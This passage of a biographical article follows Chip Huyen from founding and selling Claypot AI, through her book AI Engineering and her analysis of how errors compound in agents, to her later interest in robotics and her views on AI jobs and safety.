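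The hard part is checking the new model, because a test set from last month cannot show whether it suits today's customers. Companies therefore test it on live traffic. In an ordinary A/B test, they split users at random between the old and new models until the difference is clear. A bandit algorithm sends more users to whichever model is doing better so far, while still sending some to the other, so fewer people get bad predictions. Huyen cited an experiment by Greg Rafferty of Google in which an A/B test needed over 630,000 samples and a bandit fewer than 12,000, but she did not make clear whether both had to reach the same level of certainty.

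### Founding Claypot AI

Huyen's posts suggest that she started the company in 2021. That February, she wrote that she was "building something", but named no company or co-founder. Her list of topics to study included online prediction, after machine learning in web browsers. By 2 January 2022, she had started a real-time machine learning company, prompted by the firms that contacted her after the 2020 post.

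SiliconANGLE's *GPU-powered data processing startup Voltron Data acquires Claypot AI* (2024) also dates the founding to 2021. Voltron Data's acquisition announcement (2024) gives 2022, as does BigDATAwire's *Voltron Aims to Unblock AI with GPU-Accelerated Data Processing* (2024). The BigDATAwire article describes the founders in nearly the same words as the announcement, so its date probably comes from there. The later year may refer to a formal step such as incorporation.

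Huyen was chief executive, and her co-founder, Zhenzhong Xu, became chief technology officer. According to his Sessionize speaker biography, Xu built Netflix's real-time data infrastructure from scratch between 2015 and 2021. It grew to serve more than 2,000 internal uses and process tens of trillions of events a day. He had earlier worked at Microsoft on video processing and on the system that manages its Azure data centres. Xu contributed a comparison of batch and stream processing to Huyen's 2022 post. To track each user's engagement over a 30-day trial, a batch job has to go through 30 days of data at every run, whereas a stream processor keeps a running result and adds only new data. Batch processing is still better for a single pass over a huge archive.

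Claypot's product combined batch and streaming processing so that customers didn't have to maintain both. It used batch processing when an hour's delay was acceptable and switched to streaming when a customer needed a reaction in milliseconds. In his November talk *Invisible Interfaces*, Xu (2023) argued that a machine learning platform should hide this infrastructure from data scientists behind a simple interface.

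Claypot raised an undisclosed sum from Quiet Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners. Neither the sale announcement nor the news reports give its headcount or name any customers. Claypot also had large competitors from the start. Yan noted in *Feature Stores* that Amazon had released a feature store in December 2020.

### The sale and Theseus

Voltron Data announced on 24 January 2024 that it had bought Claypot AI. Neither company disclosed the price. Wes McKinney, who created the data analysis library pandas, and Josh Patterson, a former NVIDIA director, had founded Voltron Data in 2021. The company had raised $110 million, and Claypot AI was its first acquisition.

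A month earlier, Voltron Data had launched Theseus, a query engine, or program that calculates answers from large tables, such as how much each customer spent last year. Theseus runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple operations at once. Companies mostly prepared data for AI on ordinary processors, and Voltron Data argued that this left expensive GPUs idle until the data was ready. The company claimed that Theseus was 45 times as fast as Apache Spark, a widely used engine, at a twentieth of the cost.

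GPUs have little memory, so moving data in and out can take longer than the calculation. Malpica, Aramburú and colleagues (2025) explain in *Theseus* how the engine deals with this. It splits tables into batches and gives each machine different files to read. While the GPU works on one batch, a separate part of the program fetches the next. If the GPU's memory fills up, another part moves batches that the GPU will not need soon to ordinary memory or disk. In one test on rented machines, a better program for reading files from Amazon's storage cut the running time by 75%, and fetching the needed parts of each file ahead of time cut it by a further 20%. The paper reports speeds up to four times those of Databricks' Photon engine for the same money. These are also the company's own measurements, but unlike the figure of 45, they come with a description of the hardware and the test.

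Theseus was mainly for batch work, and Voltron Data wanted to add streaming. Patterson told the news site VentureBeat that the two teams had already worked together for eight months on a streaming backend. VentureBeat suggested fraud detection and personalisation as uses for the combination, and said it was unclear when Voltron Data would integrate Claypot's technology.

Huyen joined Voltron Data as vice president of AI and open source. In *Chip Huyen's first newsletter*, she called the sale "bittersweet". "We didn't start a company to sell this early," she wrote, but she thought it was right for the team, who were happy and liked the buyer's culture. In 2018 she had said she would start a company only for a problem she wanted to spend her life on, but she sold Claypot AI after two or three years.

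The sale looks more like the purchase of a team than proof of demand for the product. Patterson stressed that all of Claypot's founding members were coming, and said that Voltron Data planned no other acquisitions but was "always looking for top talent". The announcement named no customers, which it normally would have done if the product had paying ones. The eight months of joint work do show that Voltron Data wanted streaming and knew what the team could do. But the Theseus paper, published a year and a half later, describes an engine that reads stored files, and neither Huyen nor Xu is among its 21 authors.

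Databricks announced in August 2025 that Tecton, a competitor of Claypot, would join it, according to *Feature Platforms for Real-Time ML* by the consultancy Rubinlake. Rubinlake advises, though, that a feature platform may be more trouble than it is worth for simpler batch work.

Voltron Data continued to attract investment after the purchase, including from the consulting firm Accenture in February 2025 (Accenture, 2025). Its position at the end of 2026 is less clear. Rodrigo Aramburú, one of the Theseus authors, co-wrote NVIDIA's *Get Started with GPU-Accelerated DuckDB Analytics Using the Sirius Core Extension* (2026), which introduces a different GPU query engine, developed by NVIDIA and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The post does not mention Voltron Data, and Aramburú's new project does not show whether the company or Theseus survived.

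It is also unclear exactly when Huyen left. Her website lists NVIDIA, Snorkel AI and Netflix as former workplaces, and says of the startup years that she "founded and sold an AI infra company". In the newsletter about the sale, she was already planning to use the time she had spent running a company to study difficult technical subjects, starting with GPU optimisation, and make them easier for others to understand.

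## AI Engineering, advisory work and robotics, 2023 to 2026

Huyen began writing about applications of large language models in April 2023, while still running Claypot AI. A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. It is the best-known kind of foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted by developers to many tasks. Her first post was about bringing such applications to production. Over the next year she covered training with human feedback, company strategy and open-source tools, and in July 2024 she described a whole platform for generative AI. According to the AI Engineer conference's summary on her speaker page, she treats the model as one component of an application that also needs routing, safeguards and monitoring, and adds the components gradually.

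She wrote *AI Engineering* over roughly the same period, and it covers much of the same ground. Its copyright page (Huyen, 2024) dates the first edition to December 2024, while her GitHub Stars profile gives January 2025. She adapted her 7 January 2025 post on agents from a section of the book that she considered more experimental than the rest because there was no established theory of how to build or test agents.

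Huyen's statement that the book was the most read on O'Reilly's platform in 2025 has some support from its publisher. O'Reilly's Japanese arm published a translation that November, *AIエンジニアリング* (Huyen, 加賀谷 and 菅野, 2025), and the translators wrote in their foreword that the book had been the platform's most read since it came out. They were writing before the year ended and gave no readership figures. Jon Krohn, who interviewed Huyen for SuperDataScience in June 2026, said that the book had also beaten the platform's videos and courses, but gave no source.

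Huyen uses "AI engineering" to mean building applications on existing foundation models. A machine learning engineer who wants to detect fraud collects data, trains a model and then builds a product around it. An AI engineer can start with the product, because another company has already trained a capable model and sells access to it over the internet. The engineer's work shifts to writing instructions for the model, supplying it with information and checking its open-ended answers. Huyen told Krohn that many jobs involve both kinds of engineering, and that people should start from the problem they want to solve.

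In *Common pitfalls when building generative AI applications* (January 2025), Huyen writes that some problems do not need generative AI. She recalls a team that asked a language model to schedule a household's appliances and cut its electricity bill by 30%. She asked how this compared with simply doing the laundry and charging the car after 10 p.m., when power is cheap. The team promised to check but never got back to her, and soon dropped the app.

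### A customer support assistant

One of Huyen's favourite examples is a chatbot that answers a company's customers. The simplest version sends every message to a large model. A hypothetical shop that receives 10,000 messages a day and pays two cents per answer would spend $200 a day.

Some of those messages are about unrelated topics, such as who will win an election, which the shop does not want its chatbot to argue about. Others are questions that a help page already answers, such as how to reset a password. The shop can train a classifier, a small model that sorts messages into categories, to turn away the irrelevant messages and answer the easy ones with a link. If 1,000 messages are irrelevant and 4,000 are easy, 5,000 reach the large model and the bill falls to about $100. This is ordinary machine learning, as in *Designing Machine Learning Systems*, and the classifier also makes mistakes.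 If it labels 4% of the harder questions as easy, 200 customers a day get a link that does not help them.

For the remaining messages, the engineer works on the prompt, the written instructions that go to the model with each question. Huyen told SuperDataScience that a carefully written prompt works far better than a careless one. Prompts tend to grow as people add a rule for each new failure, until the rules contradict each other. She has asked engineers whether anyone on their team has read the whole prompt, and almost nobody has. When she built a tool to research companies, its summaries kept focusing on their New York offices. She found that she had put New York in an example in the prompt, and the summaries improved after she deleted it.

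A good prompt cannot make up for missing facts. If a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones, the model needs the shop's returns policy and may invent one without it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the shop's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The program can use a vector database, which stores passages as lists of numbers so that a search can match meaning as well as words. Teams often agonise over which vector database to use, which Huyen considers a mistake when a plain keyword search would do.

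Huyen usually treats fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour you want, as a last resort. Ready-made tools make the training fairly easy, but the team then has to host the model and make it fast and cheap to run. Every two or three months, somebody also releases a general model that may outperform it. Huyen no longer fine-tunes models herself. Her rule is to find out where the system fails and apply the simplest remedy for that failure, rather than try remedies in a fixed order.

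By that rule, some teams should fine-tune early. Krohn told Huyen about a startup he co-founded, which fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama model to run on one GPU because GPT-4 would have needed many calls to do the same task. About six months later, a newer GPT model could do everything theirs did, which supports Huyen's view. But a small model can save a lot of money in the meantime. If a GPU costs $50 a day to rent and each answer from a large model costs two cents, the small model breaks even at 2,500 answers a day, not counting the engineers' time.

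Fine-tuning may also help when a style is hard to describe. One startup told Huyen that its sales assistant did not fully follow an instruction to talk like a luxury brand's concierge. Fine-tuning on a few hundred sample replies might have worked better. Her advice suits new products whose requirements keep changing, but it is weaker for a narrow, stable task that runs millions of times.

### Checking the answers

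Huyen likes to ask companies which is worse, having no AI system in production or having one without knowing whether it works. Some tell her their system has saved a lot of money, but when she asks how they know, they turn out to be guessing.

Support answers are hard to test because many wordings can be right. A common solution is an AI judge, a second model that scores the answers according to written guidelines. Some teams have reported spending 80% of their development time on the guidelines. Huyen's test of these guidelines is to have the person who wrote them, or a colleague, grade some examples by hand using only the written text.

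Huyen also wants people to keep grading outputs after launch. In the pitfalls post, she writes that the best teams she has seen have experts review 30 to 1,000 outputs every day. If the experts' scores fall while the judge's scores rise, the team should investigate the judge. Reviewers also find out what users want, which may not be what the team was measuring. LinkedIn built a chatbot to assess whether people were suited to a job, and learned that a correct answer such as "You're a terrible fit" was little use to someone who wanted to know how to close the gaps. Intuit's tax chatbot got a lukewarm reception until the company realised that users hated typing and gave them suggested questions to click on.

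After early success, a team can underestimate how much work remains. For example, LinkedIn took one month to reach 80% of the experience it wanted and four more to pass 95%.

### Agents and compounding errors

Huyen defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. In an example from her post on agents, a shop uses an agent to forecast three months of sales for a product called Fruity Fedora. The agent decides it needs past sales, then writes and runs a database query. The results are insufficient, so it writes and runs another query about past marketing campaigns. It then makes the forecast and decides it has finished. Huyen counts eight steps, and a mistake at almost any of them can spoil the result.

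If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, the eight-step forecast succeeds 66% of the time. Huyen gives success rates of about 60% for ten steps and 0.6% for 100. The blogger jsr6720 quoted her in *How AI Agents might practically work* and asked how an agent can recover once it has gone down a bad path.

The formula counts a task as failed after a single mistake, so it ignores recovery. The blog post *The Compound Accuracy Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) presents 60% as the optimistic case, arguing that the formula assumes errors are independent, visible and recoverable. The post is wrong about recovery, because an agent that repairs its mistakes does better than the formula predicts.

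The independence assumption also fails when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half its tasks and 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the correct steps are concentrated in the easier tasks, so the agent completes far more long tasks than independence would predict.

| Assumption | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% per step, independent, no repairs | 60% | 0.6% |
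| Half the tasks at 99% per step, half at 91% | 65% | 18% |
| 95% per step, four in five mistakes repaired | 90% | 37% |

A language model works from a running text of what it has done so far. Once that text contains errors, the model also makes new ones more often, according to why-how.pages.dev's *Why agents fall apart over long horizons*. This makes recovery harder, but it does not lower the 60% figure if the 95% applies to a step taken when every earlier step went right.

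Huyen returned to the problem in a keynote at the AI Engineer Summit. On an artificial planning test, models did worse as the number of steps grew, though models built to reason before answering did better on long tasks. Her remedies, as listed by the AI Engineer conference, include splitting up tasks, giving the model more computation and choosing a stronger model. She also favours tools that each do one narrow job and return error messages the agent can act on.

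Long tasks can make agents expensive as well as less accurate. Huyen once had agents research prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and found that a single request could cost her one or two dollars. She discovered that an agent had made about a thousand visits to only 20 different pages, because its various search queries kept returning the same results.

Agents have improved greatly since Huyen published the 95% example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If each minute of human work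 counts as one step, a one-hour horizon implies a success rate of 98.9% per step, and a 27-hour horizon implies 99.96%. An estimate of 95% is therefore far too low for current models on steps that small.

Huyen's broader point still holds, because a company usually needs an agent to succeed more than half the time. If errors occur at a constant rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about two hours.

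METR's long time horizons also come from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This fits Huyen's experience that people still have to work out what counts as a good answer.

Everyday work seems harder for agents than benchmarks are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but only a very large error would close the gap.

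### Company work, small tools and a novel

O'Reilly's author biography for *AI Engineering* lists Huyen as still working at Voltron Data. Her GitHub Stars profile, updated after the book came out, omits the company, so she may have left around then. She has since worked directly with large companies on their AI strategies, according to *AI Engineering 101 with Chip Huyen (Nvidia, Stanford, Netflix)* in Lenny's Newsletter. This appears to be consulting, though the newsletter names no clients.

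One biography also connects her with Convai, which makes talking characters for games; OctoAI, which ran AI models for other businesses; and the photo-editing company Photoroom. Huyen mentions none of the three in her own November 2026 biography. It is unclear whether she advised, invested in or consulted for them.

Huyen also builds what she calls micro tools, mostly for her own use. Sniffly is a dashboard that shows how someone uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and what errors come up. GoodAIList searches GitHub every day for new open-source AI projects that match her keywords, then uses a model to explain, sort and rank them. KilledByGPT is a game about which products can withstand competition from AI.

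Huyen has also returned to fiction. *Entanglements That Never End* came out as an early ebook in 2025, with the official release planned for December 2026. It follows a young Vietnamese woman, Linh, over fourteen years as she learns the consequences of treating every relationship, including love, as a calculation. Huyen is also considering a novel in which an AI narrator explains how AI works, but told Krohn she was not sure she would write it.

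### Software and robots

GoodAIList drew about 300,000 views in a week. The day after Huyen posted it, a stranger emailed to say that he loved it and had used AI to build an exact copy. She did not know whether to feel flattered. In the SuperDataScience interview, she concluded that anyone can now copy existing software and that the cost of building it is approaching zero, but its value is not. A program that saves a company a million dollars saves the same amount whether it took a year or an afternoon to write, though its maker may find it harder to charge for.

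Huyen thinks many of the remaining problems are between people. A founder pitched her a platform for coordinating agents, which he said would fix poor communication between product managers and engineers. She replied that the problem was not technical, and doubted that another tool would make the two groups get along. She also sees a lot of room to improve how people work with AI. She has felt like a nerd sitting in an Uber with her laptop open to keep her coding agent running.

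Her new interest is physical AI, which acts in the world through robots, vehicles or other machines. She sees it as an extension of her work on agents. A coding agent makes edits and runs commands on a computer, much as a self-driving car steers and brakes on the road. Software usually comes with documentation, so a programmer can look up what a function returns and what its error codes mean, but nobody has written down how hard a robot can squeeze each object before it breaks. People learn this by handling things. Several well-funded companies are trying to build world models, which learn to predict how the physical world behaves, so that robots can use them to plan.

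Huyen distinguishes between reasoning and movement in robots, a distinction she borrows from the head of Unitree, a Chinese robot maker. A robot may correctly plan how to open a door and then trip over a wire. Unitree's robots have performed kung fu by combining about 20 movements that the company had recorded, and its chief executive expected them to generate arbitrary movements within six months.

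Engineers can also adapt the world to robots. One delivery robot had to ask a pedestrian to press the button at a crossing, but some cities now let robots signal the traffic light electronically. When Huyen tried to buy robots, many of the American companies she approached had none to sell, while Chinese companies asked which model she wanted.

Krohn said her own project was in "stealth" and did not describe it. Her biography from mid-November 2026 still lists no robotics company.

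### Jobs, AGI and safety

Huyen and many of her friends have been through what she calls an existential crisis about AI taking their jobs. She still describes herself as an optimist because she expects that people will never run out of problems to solve. She joked that she will still be angry at people on the internet however good the models get. An endless supply of problems suggests that useful work will remain, but people may not be paid to do it. In her interview with Lenny's Newsletter, she also discussed why strong performers gain the most from AI coding tools, which would widen the gap between workers.

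When a listener asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, she said it depends on the definition. She believed Microsoft had already invoked the AGI clause in its contract with OpenAI, so AGI was already here by the contract's terms, though that "depends on whose legal team". This was more a joke about definitions than a forecast. She was more direct in saying "That is scary" when Krohn told her that METR lacked reliable tests longer than 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

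Huyen thinks people should limit an agent's permissions when an action is dangerous. Her example is the terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer, where one short command can delete everything. She suspects that terminals may be hard to use partly on purpose, to keep out people who have not learned to be careful. Coding agents have brought many such people to the terminal, and she would like an interface that is as powerful but easier to use.

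Huyen has also explained how companies train models with human feedback, in a May 2023 post and again for Lenny's Newsletter. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual version, if two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)), so an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The model therefore learns to produce what its raters liked, including any errors they failed to notice.

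Huyen's safety concerns in the pitfalls post are about products: people who abuse them, offensive answers, and leaks of private data. She also advises against using generative AI to detect whether a hospital patient is malnourished. In its summary of *AI Engineering* (2025), O'Reilly warns that wider use of AI creates more opportunities for "catastrophic failures", but it does so to explain why developers should evaluate their applications. According to an undated Yespress profile, Huyen also worries about a few technology giants controlling AI and favours common standards and open infrastructure. The profile gives no source for this, so it is weak evidence of her position.
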